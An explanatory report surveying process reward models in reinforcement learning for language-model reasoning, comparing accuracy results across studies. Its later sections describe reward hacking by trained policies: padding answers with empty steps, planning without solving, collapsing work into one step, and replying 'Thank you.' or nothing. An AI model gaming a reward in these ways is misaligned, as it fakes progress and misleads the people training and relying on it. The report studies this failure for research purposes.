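# Reward hacking with learned process reward models in reinforcement learning: when the reward rises and accuracy does not

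## What is a process reward model, and how does it enter training?

A process reward model (PRM) is a learned model that scores the individual steps of a language model's written reasoning. Its scores can be used to choose the best of several finished solutions to a maths problem. They can also be used in reinforcement learning, in which a language model produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce responses like those that received higher rewards. The PRM then provides a reward for each step, usually in addition to a reward for a correct final answer. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the language model gains reward in ways that do not serve the reward's intended goal, for instance by writing steps that score well but do not help solve the problem.

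In this report, the policy is the language model being trained. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training. The verifier is a program that compares a rollout's final answer with the known answer and returns right or wrong.

### One problem, two kinds of score

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses a short algebra problem as an example. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The answer is 14. The table compares a correct four-step solution with one that has an error in the third step. The PRM scores are invented for illustration, on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

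| Step | Correct solution | PRM score | Solution with a slip | PRM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the numerator x. The denominator is 3x − 7. | 0.98 | Call the numerator x. The denominator is 3x − 7. | 0.98 |
| 2 | So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. | 0.97 | So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. | 0.97 |
| 3 | Cross-multiply: 5x = 6x − 14. | 0.95 | Cross-multiply: 5x = 6x − 7. | 0.10 |
| 4 | So x = 14. | 0.96 | So x = 7. | 0.20 |
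| Verifier | | 1 | | 0 |

The verifier checks only the last line. It returns 1 for the correct solution and 0 for the faulty one, even though the first two steps of the faulty solution are sound. The PRM scores each of the four steps in both solutions, and the drop at step 3 of the faulty one shows where the reasoning went wrong.

Comparing whole solutions requires combining the PRM's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct, about 0.87 for the correct solution and 0.02 for the faulty one. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the lowest step score instead, here 0.95 and 0.10. Adding the scores is also common in reinforcement learning.

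Developers also have to decide what counts as a step. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on a new line. Other systems split a response at blank lines or special markers. In all these cases, the formatting of the response determines where steps begin and end, so a policy that changes its formatting also changes how many scores it receives.

### Where the step labels come from

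A PRM learns from solutions with labeled steps. Lightman and colleagues had human annotators read solutions from a version of GPT-4 and mark each step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative, or neutral (ambiguous, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid). The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team sent annotators many solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

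They trained the PRM only on steps up to and including the first incorrect one. Other projects also label the later steps. *AutoPRM* (2024) follows a rule from Uesato and colleagues (2022), under which annotators look for the first significant error, meaning a step that is wrong or that makes the right answer unreachable unless someone revises it. Steps before that point count as correct and later ones as incorrect. Under this rule, step 4 of the faulty solution above is incorrect, even though x = 7 follows from the previous line.

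Human marking is slow and expensive. Wang and colleagues replaced it with sampling. They take a problem with a known answer, cut a solution off after a given step, and let a second language model (the "completer") finish it N times. The step's label depends on how many of these completions arrive at the right answer:

- hard label = 1 if at least one of the N completions reaches the right answer, otherwise 0
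- soft label = the number of completions that reach the right answer, divided by N

With N = 8, they labelled around 170,000 solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 270,000 to competition problems from MATH. They trained on the hard labels, mainly because they fit an ordinary language-model training pipeline.

*LeanPRM* (2026) reports that step labels still come mostly from human annotators or from the outcomes of sampled continuations. *ScalePRM* (2025) notes that human annotation is expensive and that automatic methods generally need problems with known answers. It tries to avoid both limits by having a model check each step several times independently and combining the verdicts. A smaller line of work takes labels from formal tools such as the theorem prover Isabelle, which can prove that a step is valid only if someone can express the reasoning formally.

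Automatic step labels have been checked, but the available checks are small. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), on PRMs for writing software tests, compares the success rate of completions after a step with the rate before it, and labels the step positive if the relative score clears a threshold. When people reviewed 450 of these labels by hand, they corrected 46, about one in ten. *PRO-Step* (2026), on models that search for documents before answering, used a language model as the labeller, and human reviewers agreed with 84% of its step labels in a sample of 50 responses. The labeller's agreement with a stronger AI model was high for steps that give an answer but close to chance for steps of pure reasoning (a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), because it was difficult to judge whether a reasoning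 step added anything new and useful. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that audit, so the number is rough, but a PRM needs to make this same judgement to tell a productive step from padding.

### What a high score means

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates PRMs that predict whether a step is correct from PRMs that predict how likely the solution is to succeed from that step. Training on the human marks in PRM800K produces the first kind, and training on sampled completions, as in *Math-Shepherd*, produces the second.

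The two meanings can disagree in either direction. Suppose the completer continues the faulty solution from step 3, and in two runs out of eight it corrects the error and reaches 14. The soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1, so an incorrect step enters the training data as a good one. Now suppose someone inserts "Note that 14 is an even number" into the correct solution just before the last line. The remark is true and doesn't lower the chance of finishing correctly, so completions from that point will still mostly succeed. The step gets a high label under both meanings, even though it adds nothing to the solution.

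Some labelling schemes account for such steps. *VersaPRM* (2025) has a middle category, "OK", for steps that are correct but redundant or that make only partial progress. The neutral label in PRM800K could also cover some of them. But a PRM with a single score per step still has to place these steps somewhere on its scale, and Lightman and colleagues left open whether neutral should count as positive or negative. Other designs, such as the one Liu and colleagues report, train one model with two outputs, one for the step's correctness and one for its potential.

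### Scoring heads, written judgements and rubric judges

Most PRMs in reinforcement learning are language models adapted to output a number. Developers either replace the part that predicts the next word with a small layer that produces a score, called a scoring head, or use the probability the model assigns to one of two special label words. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call these discriminative PRMs in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*. One pass over a response scores every step, so these models need little enough compute to run on the many thousands of rollouts in a training run.

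A generative PRM writes a critique of the step before giving its verdict. Developers often turn the verdict into a number by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" at the end of the critique. Writing a critique lets the model check a calculation and gives people an explanation they can read, but it takes much longer than producing a score alone.

A rubric judge is a language model prompted with a list of criteria, which it applies to the reasoning as a whole. It may need no training for the task, and it can grade work that has no single right answer. But Liu and colleagues point out that if the rubric omits an important requirement or includes an irrelevant one, the reward can be misleading even when the judgement is fluent.

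Another kind, the implicit PRM, needs no step labels. Developers train a model on whole responses marked right or wrong, then score each step by how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the original.

All of these scorers are learned. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts them with programmatic checks and argues that PRMs make rewards vulnerable to gaming again, now at the step level, after verifiers had removed that vulnerability at the answer level.

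### How a reward changes the policy

In each round of training, the training program samples rollouts from the policy on a batch of problems, assigns rewards, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make some tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time) more likely and others less likely. The direction and size of the adjustment depend on the advantage, which measures how much better or worse a rollout or step scored than a baseline. A positive advantage makes the tokens in that rollout or step more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and a larger value in either direction produces a larger adjustment.

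Most work in this area uses one of two algorithms, which differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward still to come at each point in a response. The advantage is the reward that actually followed minus that prediction. PPO also computes the ratio of each token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout. The update stops gaining from moving this ratio away from 1 beyond a set limit, which keeps one batch from changing the policy too much. PPO can easily use rewards for single steps, and Wang and colleagues gave the policy a reward at the end of every step.

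Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the value model, which saves a good deal of memory. It samples a group of rollouts on the same problem and uses the group as its own baseline:

advantage of a rollout = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight rollouts are right and earn 1 while the other six are wrong and earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right rollout an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The standard form of GRPO assigns a rollout's advantage to every token in it. Using a PRM therefore requires either combining its step scores into one number per rollout or changing the algorithm to use them step by step.

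Both algorithms usually include a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty grows as the policy assigns its own responses a higher probability than the starting model would, and it is meant to keep the policy from producing strange text that happens to score well. A coefficient, β, sets the penalty's strength, and its value varies a lot across papers. Wang and colleagues used 0.04, and Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used 0.1 in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) lists an initial value of zero.

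### Why add a process reward

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. If the verifier is sound, more reward means more correct answers. But an outcome reward gives little feedback, because a response may run to dozens of steps and training receives only a single 1 or 0 at the end.

This matters most on hard problems. When all rollouts in a GRPO group get the same reward, each one equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. Only the drift penalty, if there is one, still acts on the policy. Agrawal and colleagues give the probability of such a tie for a problem that the policy solves with probability p and a group of G rollouts:

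probability of a tie = pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight rollouts per group, ties happen in under 1% of groups if the policy solves the problem half the time, but in about 66% if it solves the problem one time in twenty. In nearly all of the ties on the harder problem, every rollout is wrong. These ties stall training on the problems where the policy has the most to learn, whereas ties among right answers do little harm because the policy can already solve those problems.

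Agrawal and colleagues counted how often this happens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 45.6% of MATH problems yielded no reward before training, and 39.9% yielded none after one full pass of GRPO over the data. On DAPO-MATH, a harder collection, the share fell from 82.9% to 78.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model did only slightly better. Both models are small by present standards, and a stronger one would tie less often on MATH, but the DAPO-MATH figures suggest that the problem returns when the questions get harder.

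Outcome rewards also give every right answer the same credit, so a rollout that reaches 14 by sound algebra and one that reaches it through two canceling errors both receive a reward of 1. Lightman and colleagues note that models trained on outcomes regularly reach correct answers by incorrect reasoning. Even within a sound solution, GRPO with an outcome reward reinforces the decisive step and an irrelevant remark equally.

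A PRM is meant to help with all of this. Even if all eight rollouts on the fraction problem fail, one that sets up the equation correctly and makes a mistake at step 3 can score higher than one that goes wrong at step 1, which gives the policy a training signal. In practice, results have been mixed.

### The mixed reward

Gao and colleagues wrote down the most direct way to combine the two kinds of reward. For a question q and a solution s with K steps, the policy π should maximise the average, over questions and sampled solutions, of

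α · [PRM(step 1) + … + PRM(step K)] + Correct(q, s) − β · log[π(s | q) / π₀(s | q)]

The first term is the sum of the PRM's scores for all the steps, weighted by the coefficient α. The PRM scores each step in the context of the steps before it. Correct(q, s) is 1 if the verifier marks the answer correct and 0 otherwise. The last term penalizes drift from the starting model, π₀.

In their PPO experiments, Gao and colleagues gave step scores a weight of 1 and a right answer a weight of 5. With these weights, and leaving out the drift penalty, the correct solution in the table above receives 3.86 for its steps and 5 for its answer, a total of 8.86. The faulty solution receives 2.25, all for its steps. The correct solution scores higher, as it should, and the faulty one still receives some reward for its two good lines. However, the sum has no fixed upper limit, because the policy chooses K.

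Some methods that use a PRM leave the verifier out of the reward. They reduce the step scores to a single number, by taking the product or minimum, and train on that alone. Agrawal and colleagues call this "PRM-as-ORM", where ORM stands for outcome reward model, a learned scorer of whole responses. In these runs, no term directly rewards a correct answer, which matters when interpreting the results.

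### Training accuracy, reward-model preference and the gap between them

When training uses a PRM, the reward can rise without the policy solving more problems, so researchers track reward and accuracy separately.

Training accuracy is the share of training rollouts whose final answer the verifier marks correct. It differs from held-out test accuracy, which is measured on other problems and often with a different sampling method. Because the verifier checks only the final answer, a correct answer reached by bad reasoning counts in full.

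Reward-model preference refers to which of the policy's own rollouts the PRM scores higher. The simplest measure is the mean PRM score of the rollouts at each point in training. Another is to compare two rollouts and record which one gets the higher score.

The reward-accuracy gap is the divergence between the mean PRM score and accuracy during training. If the mean score climbs from 0.40 to 0.80 during a run while training accuracy stays at 35%, the gap has widened. The directions of the two curves show the gap. Subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong, because a mean PRM score of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of anything is correct, and a different rule for combining step scores would give a different number for the same rollouts.

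A PRM's scores can also disagree with the verifier before training begins. Agrawal and colleagues found that PRM scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, a test set of 500 MATH problems. The match was much worse on OlympiadBench and worse still on DAPO-MATH, and many correct solutions received low scores. These results measure the PRM's errors on a fixed set of solutions, while the reward-accuracy gap concerns what happens during training, when the policy begins to change its solutions in response to the scores.

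## Does adding a process reward raise or lower accuracy?

Adding a process reward has raised accuracy in some experiments and lowered it in others. Researchers test the effect by training the same policy twice on the same problems, once with only an outcome reward and once with a mix of outcome and process rewards, and comparing accuracy on held-out problems. Adding up the raw step scores has sharply lowered accuracy, in one case to less than half of what it was before training. Limiting the total reward a response can get from its steps has often raised accuracy, usually only slightly, but has lowered it in some runs.

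### An early result: raw step scores cut accuracy by more than half

In 2024, Gao and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, for five epochs (full passes over the training questions). Their PRM started from the same model and learned from *Math-Shepherd*-style automatic labels, with eight completions per step. They measured accuracy on the MATH test set with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and with sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

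| Training reward | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Outcome reward | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Outcome reward + learned outcome score | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Outcome reward + raw process reward, epoch 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Outcome reward + normalised process reward, epoch 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Outcome reward + normalised process reward, epoch 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |

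One epoch of training with the raw process reward lowered greedy accuracy from 24.90% to 11.16%, even though the reward for a correct answer was five times the largest possible reward for a step. Gao and colleagues reported this early figure because accuracy got much worse in later epochs.

Normalising the step scores by their mean and standard deviation only delayed the fall in accuracy. At epoch 2, the policy was within a percentage point of the outcome-only run on greedy accuracy and level with it on sampled accuracy. Accuracy dropped sharply from the third epoch on, so the normalised process reward would have seemed harmless if training had stopped after two epochs.

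Adding the learned outcome score, which rates the whole response, had almost no effect. The damage therefore came from rewarding individual steps, not simply from including a learned model in the reward.

Gao and colleagues then used two methods, which they call Clip and Delta, to stop extra steps from raising the total process reward without limit. With both methods, the same policy reached 31.44% greedy accuracy, 0.86 points higher than with the outcome reward alone. They repeated the comparison on five more Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Four gained between 0.22 and 0.68 points, and Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct lost 0.42. On a test set of 5,000 problems, 0.42 points is 21 problems, so repeating the training could plausibly reverse several of these results. Sampled accuracy is a more consistent sign of a benefit, since it rose on all six models, by 0.41 to 1.84 points.

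### What model developers concluded

Developers were already training with learned rewards before these figures appeared. DeepSeek used process rewards in reinforcement learning in its 2024 DeepSeekMath paper, which introduced GRPO, and Gao and colleagues took their normalised variant from that paper. Alibaba also trained its Qwen2.5-Math models with a learned reward, though its reward model scored whole responses. Gao and colleagues pointed out that nobody had analysed these reward models in enough detail to tell whether they added anything to the verifier's signal.

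DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a motive for its own work, and also cites the report on the danger that rewards from a neural network lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5, which the paper gives as examples of recent progress in reasoning, both learned from verifiable rewards.

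The R1 verdict carried weight because its developer had used process rewards before. But it is based on one company's experience with its own training system, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of two runs that differ only in the reward.

### Opposite results on the same five benchmarks

Cheng and colleagues suspected that the problem was how training used the PRM's scores. PRMs worked well for choosing among finished solutions, where researchers usually judge a solution by its worst step. In training, researchers usually added up the step scores instead. Cheng and colleagues therefore made the worst step score determine the process reward, an approach they call min-form credit assignment. They trained with RLOO, which uses a group baseline much as GRPO does.

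One study trained a process reward model (PRM) on the human labels in PRM800K, then trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Each model had one run with only the verifier, one with only process rewards, and one with a mixed reward. In the mixed run, a random tenth of the problems had answers, so the verifier could reward correct answers on about 800 problems, and the policy learned only from the PRM's scores on the other 7,200.

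In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler way to combine process and outcome rewards. Their "Blend" averages the PRM's scores over the steps of a response, multiplies the average by a weight, and adds it to the outcome reward. They trained with GRPO on NuminaMath, a collection of nearly 860,000 problems with known answers. The scores came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Alibaba's researchers had trained on responses from Qwen models.

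The two papers used the same five maths benchmarks and shared two starting models, but got opposite results. In the table, the averages are scores out of 100, and the five columns on the right give the change in points from the outcome-only run to the mixed run.

| Comparison | Outcome only, average | Mixed, average | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | Olympiad Bench | AIME24 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
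| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3 | 53.3 | +3.2 | +0.3 | +2.3 | −3.3 | +22.5 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8 | 47.6 | +4.8 | +5.2 | +4.0 | 0.0 | +5.0 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.6 | 43.3 | +1.8 | +3.7 | +1.2 | +6.7 | 0.0 |
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −5.4 | −6.4 |
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | −2.7 | −1.3 | −1.9 | −1.3 | −2.0 |
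| Ye and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6 | 15.7 | −13.3 | −5.7 | −8.0 | −4.0 | −8.4 |

The largest average gain, 5.0 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, comes mostly from AMC23, a test with only 40 problems. The mixed run solved nine more of them than the verifier-only run, which accounts for 4.5 of the 5.0 points. Without AMC23, the averages are 45.3 for the verifier-only run, about 46 for the mixed run, and 45.4 for the run with process rewards only. A score near 60% on 40 problems has a standard error of almost 8 points, so the jump on AMC23 is large, but much of it could be luck.

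Cheng and colleagues also report each run's best checkpoint, chosen from copies of the model that they saved every 50 training steps. Picking the best of ten or more copies tends to inflate a score, especially on small tests where scores fluctuate. It also leaves out what happened later in the run. The process-only run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3 at its best checkpoint, but the share of right answers dropped sharply from step 270 while the process reward kept rising.

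The result on Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing, with a gain of 3.8 points and four of the five benchmarks up by 4 to 5.2 points. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B the gain is 2.7 points, and half of it comes from solving two more problems on AIME24, which has only 30. With the process reward only, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.6 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 40.3, compared with 43.8 and 40.6 with the verifier only.

Even matching the verifier-only runs would be notable, because the mixed runs had only a tenth of the known answers. Runs that used the PRM also reached a given accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps that the verifier-only run needed. But the PRM carried information from hundreds of thousands of human step labels, which the verifier-only runs did not have. The comparison is good evidence that a PRM can replace most of the known answers, but it doesn't measure what the PRM would add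 if every problem had a known answer.

Small tests also distort the 2.6-point accuracy loss that Ye and colleagues found on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. AIME24 and AMC23 account for about 2.4 of those points, and accuracy on the other three benchmarks barely changed. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 sampled responses per problem, which removes much of the randomness in generating answers but doesn't account for variation between training runs. The losses they found on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and on Llama are harder to dismiss, because accuracy fell on all five benchmarks.

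### Gains from averaged scores

*ReasonFlux-PRM* complicates matters, because it reports gains from a reward much like Blend. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) introduces a PRM for long reasoning traces and tests it in GRPO with this reward:

mixed reward = (1 − β) · outcome reward + β · process reward

The process reward combines the average step score with a score for the whole response. Both depend on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which graded the soundness of steps for the PRM's training data. It also extracted the general strategy behind each solution, and the team then measured how often a policy following that strategy reached a right answer.

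With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, accuracy averaged over four benchmarks was 32.6% with the outcome reward alone and 36.4% with the new PRM. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model already trained to write long chains of reasoning, accuracy was 56.3% with the outcome reward alone and 61.3% with the PRM. Some of this gain may come from what the PRM learned from GPT-4o. The comparison also omits the two policies' scores before training, so we can't tell how much the outcome reward alone changed their accuracy.

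The same experiments included Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM that Ye and colleagues used. It raised the averages by 0.8 and 2.2 points. Of the eight individual results, six were better than with outcome-only training, one was equal, and one was 0.3 points lower. So when the same PRM's scores were averaged over steps and added to the outcome reward, accuracy rose slightly in one paper and fell in the other.

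One possible reason is that the process reward was weighted too heavily. Ye and colleagues set the weight to 0.8 because that value worked best of the four tested in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, where accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 73.6% at β = 0.1 to 76.8% at β = 0.8. But that test used a different PRM and a different policy, and a weight that suits one PRM may be too high for another. Ye and colleagues describe each method as tuned to its best setting, yet they report no trials of other weights for Blend.

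*Rewarding Progress* (October 2024) also reports that adding a process reward raised accuracy, by 6% over an outcome reward alone, and that the policy needed five to six times fewer samples to learn. The paper's PRM estimates how much a step changes the chance of success when a separate model, the "prover", finishes the solution, so a true but useless step should score near zero.

The evidence for implicit PRMs is less direct. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards, a method that derives step rewards from the verifier's results during training. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, a model its developers had trained with this method averaged 48.9, and a model another group had trained on verifier rewards averaged 48.0. Both models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B but came from separate projects, so the data or training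 settings could explain the 0.9-point difference.

### Prompted judges and agent tasks

More recent comparisons often replace the trained PRM with a language model prompted to judge the reasoning. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers that check reasoning as well as answers, includes a training experiment with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. It compares a reward based only on the final answer with one that also requires the reasoning to be sound and consistent with the answer. The stricter reward raised the average over seven benchmarks from 43.15 to 47.07. AIME24 rose from 28.85 to 37.14, but SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, fell from 41.26 to 31.60. Unlike a sum of process and outcome rewards, this kind of reward gives no credit for convincing reasoning when the answer is wrong.

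In medicine, *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) added a reward for calling the right specialist agents to the outcome reward. With Qwen3-4B, those calls had an accuracy of 0.082 after outcome-only training and 0.455 after training with the combined reward. Final-answer accuracy improved in four of six settings, but four or more improvements in six would occur by chance about a third of the time, so the experiment doesn't establish that the added reward improves final answers.

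Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) report a larger drop from adding a process reward in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit movie trailers with software tools. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each turn of the agent's work, and a different Gemini model helped score the finished edits. The process part of the advantage had half the weight of the outcome part. The average task score rose from 0.284 before training to 0.413 after GRPO with the outcome reward alone, but only to 0.334 with the process reward added.

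Much of that loss came from unfinished work, because the agent ran out of its budget in 44.1% of test runs, compared with 0.3% after outcome-only training. This comparison is one of the most recent and uses a newer policy and a capable judge, but it still shows the pattern that Gao and colleagues found with a small PRM in 2024.

### What separates the gains from the losses

The clearest difference comes from how the step scores enter the reward. Cheng and colleagues repeated their mixed run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but summed the step scores, using the same problems and PRM as in the run that reached 53.3. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average benchmark score was around 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. Together with the effect of Clip and Delta in Gao and colleagues' experiments, this is strong evidence that summing raw step scores causes harm.

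Accuracy can fall even when the step scores aren't summed. Blend averages them, so a response can't raise its reward without limit by adding steps, but accuracy still fell. The PRM's scores did contain useful information. When Ye and colleagues used them only to select which rollouts to train on, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an average accuracy of 51.7, compared with 49.9 for ordinary GRPO. A better PRM didn't help Blend, which had an average accuracy of 47.3 with the 7-billion-parameter PRM and 47.5 with a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter one.

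A mismatch between the PRM and the policy may explain part of the loss. Blend lowered accuracy by 7.9 points for Llama but by only 1.9 and 2.6 points for the two Qwen models, and the PRM was trained on Qwen's responses. The comparison included only one Llama model, so this explanation is a guess. The effect of model size is also largely untested. The policies in the maths experiments by Gao, Cheng, Ye and their colleagues had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues call for tests on larger ones.

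The effect of a process reward also depends on how long it stays in use. In one 50-update run, Zhao and colleagues reduced its weight to zero between updates 20 and 30. The final score was 0.447, compared with 0.413 for outcome-only training and 0.334 for the run that kept the weight fixed. The judge and the tasks were the same, so the process reward was useful early and harmful later. The same timing would explain why normalised step scores looked acceptable to Gao and colleagues at epoch 2 and disastrous at epoch 5. A comparison can therefore favour training with or without a process reward, depending on when the researchers stop training or which checkpoint they report.

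The effect may also depend on how much information the outcome reward already contains. When several rollouts in a GRPO group begin with the same steps, the share that succeed is a rough estimate of how good those steps were. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, training with GRPO is equivalent to training with a process reward built from such estimates. If so, a separate PRM should add least when the policy gets many attempts at a problem and some succeed, and more when answers are missing, as they were for nine-tenths of the problems in the mixed runs by Cheng and colleagues.

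The film-editing results fit this explanation. Most of the gain from the decaying process reward came from Fine Cut, a task that took more than 60 turns on average after outcome-only training. Its score rose from 0.201 to 0.293, while the average of the three shorter tasks barely changed, from 0.559 to 0.568. Even the fixed process reward raised the Fine Cut score, to 0.239. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long attempts mix good and bad turns, which a single reward at the end does not distinguish. The untrained model's attempts did mix good and bad turns most on Fine Cut, but the judge that labeled the turns also supplied the process reward.

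## How does a model please the scorer without solving the problem?

As accuracy fell, the policies' writing visibly changed. One policy split its work into more than a hundred tiny steps, others put everything into a single step, and others stopped attempting the problem. Each behavior earned a high reward because of a flaw in the scorer or in the rule for combining its scores.

### Padding a solution with steps that do nothing

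Gao and colleagues examined what their policy wrote after training with the raw process reward. One question asked for the tenth term of the sequence beginning 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The response opened with five generic steps: "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". The PRM scored them between 0.93 and 0.98, although none names a pattern, gives a formula or computes anything. By the end, the steps were just an emoji (0.20), "ready" (0.12) and "nothing" (0.13). The whole response received a total reward (return) of 146.42. Since a step can earn at most 1 and a right answer earns 5, the response must have had more than 140 steps.

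Filler steps like these earn process reward but do not help solve the problem. The PRM mistakenly scored the opening ones, which were empty headings, as highly as sound algebra. It correctly gave the closing ones low scores, but those scores were still above zero, so even "nothing" added to the sum.

To check that the reward was at fault, Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions without using a trained policy. They added nonsense steps to the end of some and repeated a middle step in others. The padded solutions earned far higher returns than the originals.

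The step labels probably contribute to this, because labels from sampled completions rarely penalize a remark that adds nothing. Human labels do not clearly solve the problem either. On PRMBench, a benchmark of step-level errors, the PRM that Cheng and colleagues trained on human labels scored 70.2 out of 100 on soundness but only 52.2 on simplicity, the category that covers redundant steps.

Padding can also raise the reward when the total reward has an upper limit. One reward in *ScalePRM* weights the PRM's verdict on the whole solution at 0.6 and the share of steps the PRM marks correct at 0.4. If a solution contains one bad step, lengthening it from 19 steps to 39 raises that share from 95% to 97%. During training, the reward and the average number of steps rose together.

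The paper shows this growth on a problem about the number bases in which 17 divides 97. After 80 training steps, the policy's solution had 19 steps, two of which converted both numbers to ordinary notation. After 270 training steps, the solution had 39 steps, and the same conversion took nine, including one that only announced that the numbers needed converting. The policy also listed 14 among the divisors greater than 16, then took two steps to discard it. Both solutions reach the correct answer, 70, but this reward gave the lowest test accuracy of the four ways of using the PRM that *ScalePRM* compared.

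The step count grew even more under the Selective Advantage reward rule, which reinforces a successful solution only at the steps the PRM marks correct and penalises a failed one only at the steps it marks incorrect. The PRM had trouble checking very long solutions and marked few of their steps incorrect. Under the rule's formula, a long failed solution with few marked errors receives little penalty.

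### Describing a solution instead of giving one

Cheng and colleagues sorted the reward hacking in their own runs into three cases, the first of which they call "only thinking, not solving". In their example, the policy had to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which equals 12. It wrote seven neatly titled steps that describe rewriting the terms with standard identities, exploring relationships between the angles, and applying known results. The last step is a proposal to add everything up to get the final value, and the response ends without giving a number.

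A plan like this contains few statements that could be false, so a PRM that checks for errors penalizes little of it, while an attempt to carry out the plan can go wrong at every line. Cheng and colleagues trace the effect in a training example with three planning steps followed by six solving steps. The planning steps scored well, while the incorrect solving steps scored below zero, which their PRM's scale allows. With summed scores, the update made the planning more likely and the incorrect solving steps less likely. Either change would be reasonable alone, but together they teach the policy to plan and then stop.

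Reinforcing a habit like this is not always harmful. Cheng and colleagues point out that backtracking and checking one's work are also recognisable patterns, and that using them improves reasoning. Rewarding planning causes trouble because the policy can collect the reward for the pattern without doing the work that makes a plan useful.

### Writing everything as one step

In the second case, the response is a single, very long step. Cheng and colleagues' system starts a new step at each blank line. In one version of the training, they computed a baseline from the average step reward of the other responses in the group and subtracted it at every step. When two responses had the same total process reward, the one with more steps lost more. The policy learned to leave out blank lines, so the PRM had only one step to score.

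Their example asks for the length of the median to the base of a triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32. The response places the corners incorrectly on a grid, making one of the equal sides 32 and the base about 47. It then calculates correctly from these wrong positions and gets √545, about 23.3, instead of 30. A PRM that scored each line separately could have marked the placement of the corners as the error. Because the entire response was one step, the PRM could only give a single score to the correct and incorrect work together.

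*ScalePRM* reports the same behaviour under a different reward. Under a method called Global Step-Reward, each step gets +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in the solution. A correct step gets 0.05 in a twenty-step solution but 1 if it is the only step. The method compares steps from all the rollouts on a problem, so the single step scores far above average. The PRM still tried to split the one-step solution into parts, but it usually marked the first part correct, and the policy kept receiving positive advantages.

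*ScalePRM* used the same PRM in the runs that produced 39 steps and the runs that produced one. The number of steps depended on the formula for combining the PRM's scores, so we can't tell what the PRM scores highly from a rising or falling step count alone.

### Empty and polite non-answers

In the third case, the policy does not attempt the problem and instead writes "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or returns nothing. Cheng and colleagues found that every run with only process rewards eventually reached this stage.

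They attribute this to the order in which the PRM reads. A PRM with a scoring head usually reads from left to right, so its score for a step depends only on the question and the text up to that point. If a response starts with "Thank you.", the PRM gives that step a high score because it contains no mathematical error and a full solution might still follow. The response then ends, so no later step can receive a low score, and the PRM doesn't score the missing solution separately.

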